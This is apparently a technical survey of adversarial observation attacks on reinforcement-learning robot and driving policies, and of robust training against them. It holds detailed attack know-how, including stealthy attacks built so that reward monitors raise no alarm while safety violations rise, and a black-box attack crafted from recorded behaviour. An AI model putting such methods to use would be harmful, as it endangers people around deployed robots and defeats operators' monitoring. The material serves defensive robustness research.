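Training a second learner is expensive, and, as Liang and colleagues point out, a poorly trained attacker makes the policy look more robust than it is. Their method, WocaR-RL, has no attacker. It trains a critic to satisfy

Q_w(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ min over a′ in A(s′) of Q_w(s′, a′) ],

where A(s′) is the set of actions that some permitted false observation could draw from the policy in the next state s′. Convex relaxation supplies a set that contains all of these actions and perhaps a few more. If the critic learned this equation exactly, its estimate would be either correct or too pessimistic.

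Training then rewards the policy for choosing actions with a high Q_w as well as a high ordinary value, which steers it away from the bomb. WocaR-RL also includes a smoothness penalty, with more weight on states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. On BankHeist, it scored 1,220 without an attack, 1,214 under the gradient attack and 754 under PA-AD. The PA-AD score is better than with the smoothness penalty alone, but well below the clean score.

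Liang and colleagues also compared how the two-legged walkers moved. A policy trained in alternation with the PA-AD attacker hopped on one leg, while the WocaR-RL policy lowered its body. The hopping policy earned high reward under attack, but they thought its odd gait might be a sign of overfitting to that attacker.

### Hardened robots in 2021

In 2021 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, how robust a policy appeared depended heavily on the test attacker. A Hopper policy hardened with SA-PPO earned a reward of 3,705 without an attack and 3,789 under the critic-based attack, so a tester using only that attack would have found no weakness. Random noise reduced the reward to 2,710, and a learned attacker with the same budget reduced it to 1,076. The undefended policy fell to 636 under the learned attacker, so hardening helped, but far less than the critic-based test suggested.

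The next table compares training methods. Each cell gives the clean reward, then the lowest reward under any of six kinds of attack, including hundreds of separately trained attackers. For each method, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies and reported the one with median robustness.

| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
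| Critic-based attack | 2,755 / 291 | 4,058 / 733 | 5,241 / 447 | 3,469 / −672 |
| Smoothness penalty (SA-PPO) | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

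Hopper scored 291 after training on the critic-based attack, compared with 636 with no defence. The training also hurt Walker2d, but it helped HalfCheetah, raising the worst result from −660 to 447. A developer could not have predicted from the training method alone whether it would help. Hopper's clean score was 2,755, compared with 174 after a similar kind of training in 2020, so implementation details matter a great deal.

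The asymmetry is clearest on Ant. Plain ATLA trained the policy against a learned attacker throughout, yet its reward still fell from 4,894 to 33 when testers attacked the finished policy within the same budget. Adding memory raised the worst result to 716, and adding the smoothness penalty as well raised it to 3,765, about 70 percent of that policy's clean reward. Smoothness and training against a planning attacker seem to address different weaknesses. Memory alone helped little, as an LSTM policy with no robust training scored −513 on Ant and −886 on HalfCheetah under attack.

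Robust training sometimes lowered a policy's reward when there was no attack. On HalfCheetah, SA-PPO lost only about a sixth of its reward under attack, but its reward without an attack was about half that of the undefended policy.

### Broader tests in 2026

These results are five years old and predate PA-AD. In September 2026, Andam and colleagues published much broader tests of penalty-based methods. They ran 2,328 attackers against each method on each robot, using Robust Sarsa, the learned attacker and PA-AD with different settings.

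Their comparison includes Radial, a method that evaluates the usual PPO loss on a pessimistic version of the policy. This version gives good actions the lowest probability that any permitted observation could produce, and bad actions the highest. They also introduced three methods under the name RaC, for "robustness as a constraint". RaC raises the penalty's weight λ when the estimated worst case breaks a limit and lowers it otherwise, rather than fixing it in advance. RaC-SA and RaC-Radial limit the share of reward that an attacker may take, while RaC-Mono requires that the worst case never get worse from one update to the next.

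Each cell again gives the clean reward, then the lowest across the three families of attack.

| Training method | HalfCheetah (ε = 0.15) | Hopper (ε = 0.075) | Walker2d (ε = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL without penalty | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR-RL with penalty | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |
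| Radial | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| Radial with penalty | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| Smoothness penalty alone | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |

Robust training can work. On HalfCheetah, RaC-SA kept 96 percent of its reward under the worst of the attacks, and Radial kept over 99 percent, though its reward without attacks was lower. On Hopper, no method kept more than 57 percent.

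A high clean reward was a poor predictor of robustness. On Walker2d, the two policies with the highest clean rewards had the two lowest worst-case rewards. One of them, trained with the smoothness penalty, earned a reward of 401 under attack, compared with 2,908 for a Walker2d policy trained with the same penalty in the 2021 tests. The policies, settings and attackers all differ between the two papers, so a policy's training method alone is weak evidence of how well it will withstand attack.

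The row for WocaR-RL without the penalty shows why the penalty matters, though it is not a fair test of the 2022 method, which included it. If a small false reading can make the network choose almost any action, the set A(s′) is large, and estimating the worst case does not improve that worst case.

The way the policies were selected probably inflates these results. Andam and colleagues first picked policies that performed well on unperturbed observations, discarded those that did badly against 40 preliminary attackers, ran the full test on the rest, and reported the best one. The 2021 table reports a median policy instead. The rewards are also interquartile means, which leave out the worst quarter of episodes as well as the best quarter.

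### What exact worst-case training would guarantee

A defender of robust training could correctly object that all of these methods are approximations. If training found the policy that does best against its strongest attacker, no test within the same budget could produce a worse result. If v is that policy's expected reward under the strongest attacker in N, then every attacker in N, including any that a tester invents later, must leave the policy with an expected reward of at least v.

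McMahan and colleagues define a defence in this way because they think every defence against known attacks invites a new attack. An attacker could even lie about its method to get the defender to adopt a policy that suits the attacker.

The exact approach works in a small example. An agent crosses a ten-by-ten grid with patches of lava, and the attacker can act only in two corner regions. The ordinary best policy earns 3, but false observations lead it into lava and reduce its reward to −100. The best defence passes between the two regions and still earns 3, whatever the attacker does. The approach works here partly because the grid is small and a good route lies outside the attacker's reach.

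The guarantee holds only if the tester's budget is no larger than the one in training and the environment is the same. It covers only the quantity that training optimised, so a guarantee on reward does not limit the policy's safety cost. The value v may also be low, since some attackers are too strong for any policy to resist.

Training a neural network for a robot does not meet the main condition, which is to find the strongest attacker exactly. ATLA updates its attacker once per policy update, so the policy keeps changing while the attacker learns. An attacker trained against a different policy is not a reliable substitute. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports that the attack settings that work best against one defence often fail against others. An attacker tuned to an earlier version of a policy may likewise miss the weaknesses of the final one.

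The RaC methods allow a direct comparison between the reward loss targeted in training and the loss measured in testing. Andam and colleagues set the share of the clean reward that RaC-SA and RaC-Radial might lose to an attacker at 10, 20 or 50 percent. The table lists this tolerance for each reported policy beside its loss in the full test.

| Method and robot | Tolerated loss | Loss under the worst attack |
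|---|---|---|
| RaC-SA, HalfCheetah | 50% | 4% |
| RaC-Radial, HalfCheetah | 20% | 37% |
| RaC-SA, Hopper | 20% | 53% |
| RaC-Radial, Hopper | 20% | 43% |
| RaC-SA, Walker2d | 10% | 33% |
| RaC-Radial, Walker2d | 10% | 17% |

Five of the six policies lost more reward than their training was meant to allow. The comparison is rough, because the tolerance applies to discounted reward and the tests measured reward over whole episodes. But Andam and colleagues expected some violations, because they had dropped a term from the bound behind the constraint to keep training stable, and had estimated the bound's constants from the states the policy happened to visit.

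A stricter tolerance did not reliably help. On HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial's reward under the Robust Sarsa attack fell from 4,680 to 888 when its tolerance was tightened from 20 to 10 percent.

### Attacks too weak or too strong to learn from

Making the training attacker as strong as possible does not solve the problem, because a policy learns from the rewards it earns. If the attacker prevents it from earning any, every action looks equally bad and training cannot improve the policy. The Atari policies that could not recover when 80 percent of their observations were false may have had this problem. An attack that is too weak also teaches the policy nothing, because the policy can keep acting as it did before.

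The right attack strength also varies from place to place. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground, an attacker can hide nearly everything and the policy will still have time to recover. On the bridge, the same attack makes crossing practically impossible, however long the policy trains. Strong attacks near the bridge therefore help training only if there is a detour the policy can learn to take.

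The paper therefore adjusts the attack to the situation. An attack preserves a share α of the reward if a policy adapted to it could still achieve

Q_attacked(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α [ Q_clean(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a) ],

where Q_clean is the best achievable value without an attack and Q_worst is the best achievable value under the strongest attack allowed. If these are 100 and 20, then α = 0.6 requires that at least 68 remain within reach. In practice, a critic estimates how much reward the policy would earn at each attack strength. Training looks for the greatest strength that meets the requirement and then draws strengths at random around a scale set by it, so that the policy also meets weaker attacks and occasionally much stronger ones.

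The experiments took a HalfCheetah policy that had already learned to run and continued training it under attack. Policies trained at one fixed attack strength coped with that strength at test time, but not with much stronger attacks or even much weaker ones. Drawing the strength at random from the whole range gave broader protection. Adjusting the strength with α = 0.6 worked better than either method, both with and without an attacker.

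These are averages over three training runs on one robot, and the test attacker found its perturbations with the same gradient method as the training attacker. The results show the policy can handle attacks of different strengths, but an attacker that learns to plan against the finished policy would be a harder test.

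## Why is falling reward a poor measure of lost safety?

The robust training tests above ranked attacks by how much they reduced reward. Ranking attacks by safety cost can reverse the order. Liu and colleagues attacked a simulated car that earns reward by driving fast around a circle and incurs a safety cost of 1 for every step outside a marked region. The maximal action difference attack cut the car's reward from 447 to 181, and the average safety cost was 4.9 per episode. Random noise with the same budget cut the reward only to 404, but the average safety cost was 29.6.

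A tester who looked only at reward would have called the first attack severe and the second mild. The circle is wider than the safe region, so a car that follows it closely goes out of bounds, while one that drives badly may never get near the edge.

### Policies that earn more by breaking the limit

Let π* be the best safe policy, the one with the highest reward J among all policies whose cost C stays within the limit κ. Liu and colleagues call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than π*, and a task tempting if it has at least one such policy. A driving policy that ignores the speed limit is a typical example of a tempting policy.

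Every tempting policy breaks the limit. A tempting policy π′ has J(π′) > J(π*) by definition, but no safe policy has a higher reward than π*. So π′ is not safe, which means C(π′) > κ.

By definition, no safe policy earns more reward than the best safe policy. So if an attacker makes that policy earn more than before in a test, it must now be unsafe.

Liu and colleagues also proved that in a tempting task the best safe policy uses up its whole allowance, so that C(π*) = κ. Suppose the limit is 5, and someone proposes a best safe policy with a cost of 2 and a reward of 100. A tempting policy has a cost of 20 and a reward of 160. Now build a third policy that rolls a die at the start of each episode, follows the tempting policy for the whole episode if it rolls a six, and otherwise follows the safe one. Its average cost is 20/6 + 5 × 2/6 = 5, which is allowed, and its average reward is 110.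 The proposed policy was therefore not the best. In general, the third policy should follow the tempting one with probability

α = (κ − C(π*)) / (C(π′) − C(π*)),

and the argument works whenever C(π*) is below κ.

The lemma requires the third policy to make a random choice once and remember it for the rest of the episode, which a policy that sees only the current observation cannot do. Liu and colleagues therefore expand the set of allowed policies to include such mixtures. They add that most environments do not need this expansion, because the attainable combinations of reward and cost form one connected region, so some ordinary policy has a cost of exactly κ. This argument does not show that such a policy is the best one.

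Like the safety limit itself, the lemma concerns the average cost over many episodes, not the cost of any one.

### Attacks that raise cost or reward

Liu and colleagues derived one attack from each result. The maximum-cost attack searches for the false observations that maximise the cost C(π∘ν). If the best safe policy's cost is already at the limit κ, any increase exceeds it. The maximum-reward attack maximises the reward J(π∘ν), as ordinary reinforcement learning does. If it raises the best safe policy's reward above J(π*), the attacked policy is tempting and therefore also exceeds the cost limit.

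In practice, both attacks use a critic. At each step they look for the ŝ in B(s) that maximises

Q_c(s, π(ŝ)) for maximum cost, or Q_r(s, π(ŝ)) for maximum reward,

where Q_c estimates the future safety cost of an action and Q_r its future reward. As in the critic-based attacks on reward, the true state stays in the first position. The attacker starts from the true observation and follows the gradient for up to 200 steps within B(s). This requires the policy's parameters and both critics. PPO does not learn action values, so Liu and colleagues trained the critics separately.

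There is a strongest attacker for maximising cost and another for maximising reward, and both can be deterministic. The proof is the same as for reward-lowering attackers, with the cost or the reward in place of the negative reward. Attackers that use the critics Q_c and Q_r only approximate the strongest ones, because these critics are calculated as if the policy will receive true observations from the next step on.

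Liu and colleagues score an attack on two measures:

- Effectiveness is the added cost, C(π∘ν) − C(π). An attack is effective if this is above zero.
- Stealthiness is the added reward, J(π∘ν) − J(π). An attack is stealthy if this is zero or more.

An attack can be effective without breaking the limit, because a rise in cost from 0 to 1 counts even when κ is 5. The second measure reflects what operators can easily watch. Sensors can usually measure speed and distance to the goal at every moment, whereas a collision gives no signal until it happens. A sharp fall in reward may therefore alert someone to the attack. Liu and colleagues considered treating a rise in reward as suspicious too, but decided against it because operators rarely set an upper limit on good performance.

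### Lowering and raising reward on the same robots

The experiments used a simulated car, drone and four-legged ant, each a robot with two tasks. On the Circle task, the robot earned reward for moving around the circle and incurred cost outside the safe region. On the Run task, it earned reward for progress towards a distant target and incurred cost for leaving a corridor or exceeding a speed limit.

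Liu and colleagues trained the policies with PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that adjusts the weight on safety cost according to how the cost compares with the limit, here 5. For each training method, they trained policies from five random seeds and tested each policy for 50 episodes under each attacker. In both training and testing, the budget was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots.

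On four of the six tasks, they also ran an attack that minimises reward. The table compares it with the maximum-reward attack on policies without robust training. Each cell gives the average reward, then the average cost.

| Task | No attack | Attack that lowers reward | Attack that raises reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 0.2 | 497 / 0.0 | 625 / 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 0.0 | 265 / 0.0 | 359 / 78.8 |
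| Ant-Run | 703 / 1.3 | 498 / 0.0 | 714 / 120.7 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 / 4.5 | 68 / 1.2 | 232 / 80.6 |

Lowering the reward made none of these robots less safe. On a Run task, a robot that earns less reward is making less progress towards the target, usually because it is moving more slowly, so the attack moved the robots away from the speed limit. Raising the reward moved them towards it. Episodes on Car-Run last 200 steps, so a cost of 184 is nearly one violation per step, yet the car's reward was 11 percent above normal.

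A monitor that tracked only reward would have raised an alarm in the third column, where the robots were safe, and shown an improvement in the fourth. In a later driving-simulator experiment by Fan and colleagues, an attack reduced the reward only slightly, from 256.5 to 246.7, while the cost, which counts steps above a speed limit, rose from 0.01 to 11.93.

A fall in reward does not show whether a policy is still safe. The action difference attack favors neither safe nor unsafe actions, and its effect on safety varied. In videos that Liu and colleagues published of the car on the Circle task, the attack ruins the driving but the car stays inside the boundaries. On Drone-Circle, the same attack cut the reward from 707 to 265 and raised the cost from 4.6 to 42.0, a higher cost than either the maximum-cost or the maximum-reward attack produced.

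Liu and colleagues improved this attack with an adaptive version that perturbs the observation only in the tenth of states where the policy's expected future cost is highest. In the other states, the policy sees the true observation and drives back towards the boundary. On Car-Circle, the adaptive version raised the cost to 21.9, compared with 4.9 for the original, and left the reward at 407, compared with 181.

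### What robust training did for safety

The next table shows the car's results under four kinds of training. "Smoothness penalty" is the PPO-Lagrangian version of SA-PPO, which penalises changes in the action.

| Task and training | Clean reward | Clean cost | Cost, adaptive action difference | Cost, maximum cost | Cost, maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run, no defence | 561 | 0.16 | 3.70 | 184.0 | 184.1 |
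| Car-Run, random noise | 557 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 183.8 | 183.9 |
| Car-Run, smoothness penalty | 534 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 13.8 | 11.8 |
| Car-Run, maximum-cost attacks | 506 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Car-Circle, no defence | 447 | 1.32 | 21.85 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| Car-Circle, random noise | 430 | 0.06 | 41.85 | 70.9 | 95.2 |
| Car-Circle, smoothness penalty | 436 | 0.34 | 7.48 | 126.3 | 94.2 |
| Car-Circle, maximum-cost attacks | 270 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.44 | 8.99 |

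The Car-Run policy trained on random noise shows how misleading a test can be. It had no violations on true observations and almost none (0.28) under the adaptive attack, but nearly one per step (184) under the maximum-cost attack, which had the same budget. The maximum-cost attack also raised the policy's reward from 557 to 584. Some of the gap between attacks may come from computation, because the maximum-cost attack took up to 200 gradient steps per observation and the action difference attacks took 60, but that can hardly explain a difference this large.

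On Car-Circle, the policy with the smoothness penalty was safer than the undefended one under the adaptive attack but far less safe under the maximum-cost attack. Under the maximum-reward attack, the penalized policy's reward rose from 436 to 469 while its cost rose from 0.34 to 94. As with the route past the bomb, the penalty does not encourage the policy to keep away from the boundary.

Training against the maximum-cost attack, with the cost limit applied to the attacked runs, worked much better. Liu and colleagues increased the attack budget gradually so that early attacks would not be too strong to learn from. On Car-Run, the finished policy had almost no violations under either attack and lost 10 percent of its clean reward. It lost 40 percent on Car-Circle, from 447 to 270, and 56 percent on Drone-Circle.

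Cost alone can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues tried the smoothness penalty with maximum-reward attacks instead of the action difference attack. The resulting drone had zero cost on the Run task under every attack they tried, but its clean reward was only 0.3, compared with 346 for the undefended drone. It stayed within the speed limit because it hardly moved. When ranking policies by safety, they therefore excluded any that earned less than 30 percent of the undefended policy's clean reward.

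### The maximum-cost attack is not the maximum

By definition, no attack within the budget can produce a higher cost than the true maximum-cost attack. Yet on the undefended Car-Circle policy, the maximum-reward attack produced a cost of 89.2, while the critic-based maximum-cost attack produced only 38.6. On Ant-Run, the costs were 120.7 and 65.6. The critic-based attack must therefore have fallen well short of the worst case.

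Liu and colleagues think the outcome depends heavily on how accurately each critic has learned its values. They tried weighted combinations of the two objectives and found that no weighting was consistently strongest.

Training against maximum-cost attacks comes with a guarantee that a policy that stays within the cost limit under the true maximum-cost attacker will stay within it under every attacker with the same budget. Test results weaken this guarantee. The Car-Circle policy trained this way had a cost of 1.44 under the attack it trained on, within the limit of 5, but 8.99 under the maximum-reward attack. For a drone trained the same way on the Run task, the costs were 3.0 and 13.5. Fan and colleagues later attacked the released Car-Circle policy with a budget of 0.10 and raised its cost to 65.

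The maximum-reward attack also did not always increase reward. On the undefended Car-Circle policy, it caused many violations but lowered the reward from 447 to 296, so it was not stealthy. A critic whose estimates are based on normal driving from the next step on can score a wide turn higher because making it once would earn more reward, even though repeating it earns less.

*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker that seeks both low reward and high cost. It minimises Q_r − λQ_c, where λ is a weight below 1, and limits how much the perturbation changes from one step to the next. On Car-Run, the maximum-cost attack raised an undefended policy's cost from 0 to 282 and its reward from 814 to 882. The combined attack lowered the reward to 684 but raised the cost only to 31. Even random noise caused more violations, with a cost of 55.

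On Ball-Run, in which a ball does the same task, the order reversed, with the maximum-cost attack causing a cost of 11 and the combined attack 242. The two attacks differ in more than their treatment of reward, so the comparison does not isolate the cause, but it does show that a policy needs testing against both. A Ball-Run policy trained against maximum-cost attacks had a cost of 4.6 under that attack and 29.3 under the combined one, though on the two car tasks the same training worked against both.

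### Safety rules in temporal logic

Engineers can write a safety rule as a cost or in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measured quantities change over time. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jiang, Liu and Kong (2026) studied tasks of the form "eventually reach the goal, and always stay out of the unsafe region".

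The logic assigns each statement a number called its robustness, which is positive if the statement holds and negative if it fails. The size shows by how much. "Eventually" takes the best value over time, "always" takes the worst, and "and" takes the smaller of its two parts. The robustness of the whole task is therefore

min(A, B),

where A is the best goal score so far and B is the worst safety score so far. Developers can use this number directly as the reward.

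Suppose a robot is still 3 metres short of the goal and has never come within half a metre of a hazard. Then A = −3, B = 0.5, and the reward is −3. If an attacker steers the robot 20 centimetres into the hazard without changing its distance from the goal, B becomes −0.2 and the reward is still −3. Small violations don't change this reward until the robot nears its goal. Jiang and colleagues conclude that an attacker who lowers the reward will mostly delay the robot.

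Their own attack aims at B. It first picks a harmful action. An attacker who knows how the system moves can calculate the action that most reduces the safety score at the next step, and one who doesn't can train a separate policy on the reversed rule, "eventually enter the unsafe region". The attack then uses gradient steps to find a false observation within the budget that brings the victim's action as close as possible to the harmful one. It rejects any false observation that makes progress towards the goal look worse than it is, so a monitor that computes the goal score from sensor readings raises no alarm.

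Jiang and colleagues tested it on four systems: a point that must reach a goal among three hazards, a car on a circular track with a wall, a motor, and a bicycle model. Without an attack, fewer than 2 percent of runs broke the safety rule. The table gives the percentage of 500 runs that broke the rule under an attack with a budget of 0.10.

| System | Safety attack, white-box | Safety attack, black-box | Critic-based, lowers reward | Learned, lowers reward | Action difference |
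|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 45.0 | 20.8 | 7.2 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Car | 84.2 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Motor | 33.6 | 19.0 | 13.2 | 16.8 | 16.0 |
| Bicycle | 44.8 | 25.8 | 14.0 | 16.8 | 18.2 |

The last three attacks had only black-box access, so it is fair to compare them with the black-box safety attack. That attack caused about three times as many violations as they did on the point and about twice as many on the car, but its lead on the motor is too small to be sure of. The other attacks were also weak at what they were designed to do, since the point still reached its goal in 88 to 90 percent of runs under them. Part of the difference may therefore come from the weakness of those attacks rather than from what they targeted.

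A second experiment separates the two explanations better. Jiang and colleagues trained policies with four standard safe reinforcement learning algorithms on the point and car tasks and added the two attacks of Liu and colleagues, adapted to black-box access. With a budget of 0.10, the three attacks from the last columns caused violations in 7 to 15 percent of runs. The maximum-reward attack caused violations in 16 to 27 percent, more than any of the three for every algorithm on both tasks, so raising the reward did more harm than lowering it.

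The maximum-cost attack caused violations in 21 to 48 percent of runs and beat the black-box temporal-logic attack in all eight comparisons at that budget. An attacker without access to the policy did better with a learned estimate of cost than with the written rule.

### Tasks without temptation

The argument so far depends on reward and safety conflicting, but in some tasks they don't. In Cart-Pole, a controller pushes a cart left and right to balance a pole. Jiang and colleagues' safety rule requires the cart to stay near the centre and the pole to stay nearly upright, which also earns the reward. With a budget of 0.03, the learned attacker that lowers reward made the controller fail in every run, while under their safety attack the controller still succeeded in 54 percent of runs. Lost reward may also be a fair sign of harm for the walking robots in the earlier sections, because a fall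 ends their reward.

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which extends the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks to teams of policies, limits the argument in the same way. The maximum-reward attack can be expected to cause harm in the environments where high-reward actions lie close to safety boundaries.

A task is not tempting if no unsafe policy earns more reward than the best safe one. Developers can ignore the safety cost when training on such a task, because the policy with the highest reward is already safe. Liu and colleagues set these tasks aside for that reason. But reward still does not measure safety in these tasks, because an unsafe policy can earn almost as much as the best safe one. If the unsafe policy earns 99 and the safe one earns 100, an attacker who makes the agent behave like the unsafe policy instead of the safe one lowers its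 reward by only 1 percent.

Whether a task is tempting also depends on the cost limit κ. If developers raise κ above any cost a policy could incur, every policy counts as safe and the task is no longer tempting, even though the car still hits the same obstacles.

Some developers put safety into the reward as a penalty, so that the policy maximises J − λC. An attacker may lower that total either by raising the cost C or by making the car late, and the total alone is not enough to tell which happened.

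### Policies that keep a margin

A trained policy can be vulnerable to attack even if it doesn't use its whole cost allowance, contrary to what the lemma about the best safe policy might suggest. With a limit of 5, the undefended policies that Liu and colleagues tested had clean costs between 0 and 1.3 on four of the six tasks and about 4.5 on the other two. The Car-Run policy had a clean cost of 0.16, but its cost reached 184 under attack.

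A policy can leave its cost allowance unused and still operate close to danger. For example, a car that always drives just below the speed limit has zero cost, but if an attacker makes it drive slightly faster throughout, it incurs a cost at every step. Reward encourages the car to drive near the limit, and cost doesn't measure how close it is.

Policies that give up some reward tend to have a larger safety margin. Among the algorithms that Liu and colleagues tested on Car-Run, PPO-Lagrangian had the highest clean reward, 561, and a cost of 184 under the maximum-cost attack. FOCOPS, another safe reinforcement learning algorithm, had a clean reward of 509 and a cost of 27 under the same attack. The relation is loose, since a third algorithm, CVPO, had a higher reward than FOCOPS, 530, and a lower cost, 23.

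Rising reward is also an unreliable sign of harm when a policy has a safety margin. An attack that raises the reward of the best safe policy makes it unsafe, but a more cautious policy can earn more and stay safe. On Car-Run, the maximum-reward attack raised the reward of the policy trained against maximum-cost attacks from 506 to 549, with a cost of 0.02. Even under attack, this policy earned less than the undefended policy did on true observations.

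How much a safety margin protects a policy depends on the attacker's budget. On Car-Run, Fan and colleagues tested FOCOPS policies that drove more slowly than the PPO-Lagrangian policy and earned less reward (721 to 794, compared with 853). With budgets up to 0.10, the slower policies had no violations, even when the attacker could use their gradients. With a budget of 0.20, their cost rose to between 29 and 68, while the faster policy's rose to 257.

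## What can an attacker do without access to the policy?

The most damaging safety attacks so far followed gradients through the policy's network, and many also used its critics. A company that deploys a robot can keep the network and critics secret, but an attacker can replace much of the information they provide with models trained on recordings of a robot at work, even if the recordings contain almost no violations.

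### Levels of access

Each attacker in this table knows less about the policy than the one before. A query means running the policy on an input the attacker chooses and seeing the action.

| What the attacker has | How it can choose a false observation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and critics | Follow the gradient of estimated future cost | Maximum-cost attack |
| Parameters | Follow the gradient of a change in the action | Maximal action difference attack |
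| Queries | Train an attacker, or a copy of the policy, on the policy's responses | Learned attacker |
| Recorded behaviour | Train models on the recordings | Demonstration-guided attack |
| Nothing | Draw a perturbation at random | Random noise |

The last three rows all count as black-box access, so the term covers very different attackers. For example, a learned attacker has to run the policy many times, which someone with only recordings cannot do.

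Every attacker in the table can alter observations before the policy receives them, and all but the last can also read the true observation first. Keeping the network secret doesn't prevent either, because both require access to the system rather than to the policy.

### Attacking a copy

According to Schott and colleagues, most black-box versions of gradient attacks first train a network, called a surrogate, to imitate the policy and then calculate perturbations for the surrogate. A perturbation transfers if it also misleads the real policy.

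A simple controller shows why transfer can work. Suppose the controller sets a car's throttle to a weighted sum of its sensor readings, with weights wᵢ. An attacker who knows the weights can shift every reading by ε in the direction that increases the throttle, for a total increase of ε Σ |wᵢ|. An attacker who knows only a surrogate with weights vᵢ has to use the surrogate's directions, and the increase is

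ε Σ wᵢ sign(vᵢ).

Readings on which the two sets of weights have the same sign add to the attack's effect, and the others subtract from it. If the signs agree on readings that carry 80 percent of the total weight, the attack keeps 80 − 20 = 60 percent of its full effect. Only the signs of the surrogate's weights matter, not their sizes. Random signs are right about half the time, so their average effect is zero.

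Two policies trained for the same task are likely to respond similarly to the changes in observation that matter. Both must slow down when the reported speed is too high, so a falsely low speed makes both accelerate. When the perturbation is small, a neural network often behaves roughly like a weighted sum of its inputs.

A surrogate supplies gradients, but it does not show which actions are dangerous. The attacks on safety described earlier obtained this information from a cost critic, a reward critic or a written safety rule.

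### An attack built from safe recordings

Fan and colleagues inferred what is dangerous from safe behaviour. Their attacker has 20 recorded episodes of a controller operating without an attack, and a practice environment for the same task that provides the task reward but no safety labels. The attacker prepares in five steps.

1. Train a dynamics model f(o, a) on the recordings to predict the next observation from the current observation and action.
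2. Run the attacker's own learner in the practice environment and collect the observations it reaches.
3. Train a constraint network ĉ to output −1 on recorded observations and +1 on the learner's.
4. Train the learner to earn reward while avoiding observations with a high ĉ, and go through steps 2 to 4 once more.
5. Freeze all three networks. The learner becomes the surrogate, π̂.

If the network in step 3 learned its task exactly, its output would be

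ĉ(o) = [ p_L(o) − p_E(o) ] / [ p_L(o) + p_E(o) ],

where p_E and p_L are the probabilities that the recorded expert and the learner reach observation o. Nothing in this formula measures safety. The score works as a substitute for safety cost if the learner, in pursuit of reward, goes where the expert avoids going, such as past the speed limit. However, the learner practises for only 12,000 steps, so the score may also be high in places it reaches through lack of skill.

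At each time step of the attack, the attacker reads the true observation o and looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

ĉ( f( o, π̂(o + δ) ) ), with every coordinate of δ between −ε and ε.

The attacker can use its own models to craft a false observation without ever querying the real policy. The surrogate chooses an action from the false observation, the dynamics model predicts where that action would lead from the true observation, and the constraint network scores the predicted outcome. The attacker adjusts the false observation over 25 gradient steps, then sends it to the real policy.

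### Results in simulation

Fan and colleagues attacked one undefended policy on each of five tasks. Four were Liu and colleagues' car and drone tasks, with 300-step episodes, and the fifth was a map in the driving simulator MetaDrive. The table gives the average safety cost per episode over 50 episodes.

| Task (smallest and largest ε) | No attack | Smallest ε | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Circle (0.05, 0.20) | 1.14 | 80.60 | 124.80 |
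| Car-Run (0.05, 0.20) | 0.10 | 1.88 | 256.62 |
| Drone-Run (0.05, 0.20) | 0.00 | 8.68 | 256.14 |
| Drone-Circle (0.01, 0.05) | 0.16 | 27.18 | 54.82 |
| MetaDrive (0.003, 0.007) | 0.01 | 7.73 | 11.93 |

With the largest budget, the car and the drone on the Run tasks broke a limit on about 85 percent of the steps in a full episode. In MetaDrive, the cost counts only the steps on which the car exceeds 10 km/h, while collisions and leaving the road end the episode without adding cost. A cost of 11.93 therefore means only about 12 steps of speeding in an episode that can last 1,001. The attack is still hard to notice, since the car kept 96 percent of its reward.

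With small budgets, access to the policy can matter a lot. On Car-Run with ε = 0.05, the critic-based attacks of Liu and colleagues caused a violation on nearly every step of an undefended policy's episode, while the attack built from recordings caused fewer than two per episode. The gap was small on Car-Circle with the same budget, where the strongest critic-based attack caused 89 violations per episode and the attack built from recordings caused 81.

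The new attack did more harm than random noise in 12 of 15 conditions (three budgets for each task). The exceptions were Car-Run at the smallest budget and Drone-Run at the two smaller ones. Random noise was the only other attack with the same access, and it is a weak baseline. In 7 of those 12 conditions, the new attack also did more harm than both the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks, which had access to the victim's critics. This more likely means that the critic-based attacks were weak than that having less access helps, because an attacker with full access could also run the new attack.

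Fan and colleagues also tested whether the recovered constraint contributes to the attack. They trained three constraint networks on the same observations with the labels shuffled, so the scores no longer separated expert from learner. With ε = 0.10, the average cost on Drone-Run was 267 with the real constraint, 84 with the shuffled ones and 129 under random noise. On Car-Circle, the costs were 101, 53 and 39. The attacks in this test used the victim's own gradients, so the results measure the value of the constraint but not of the whole black-box attack.

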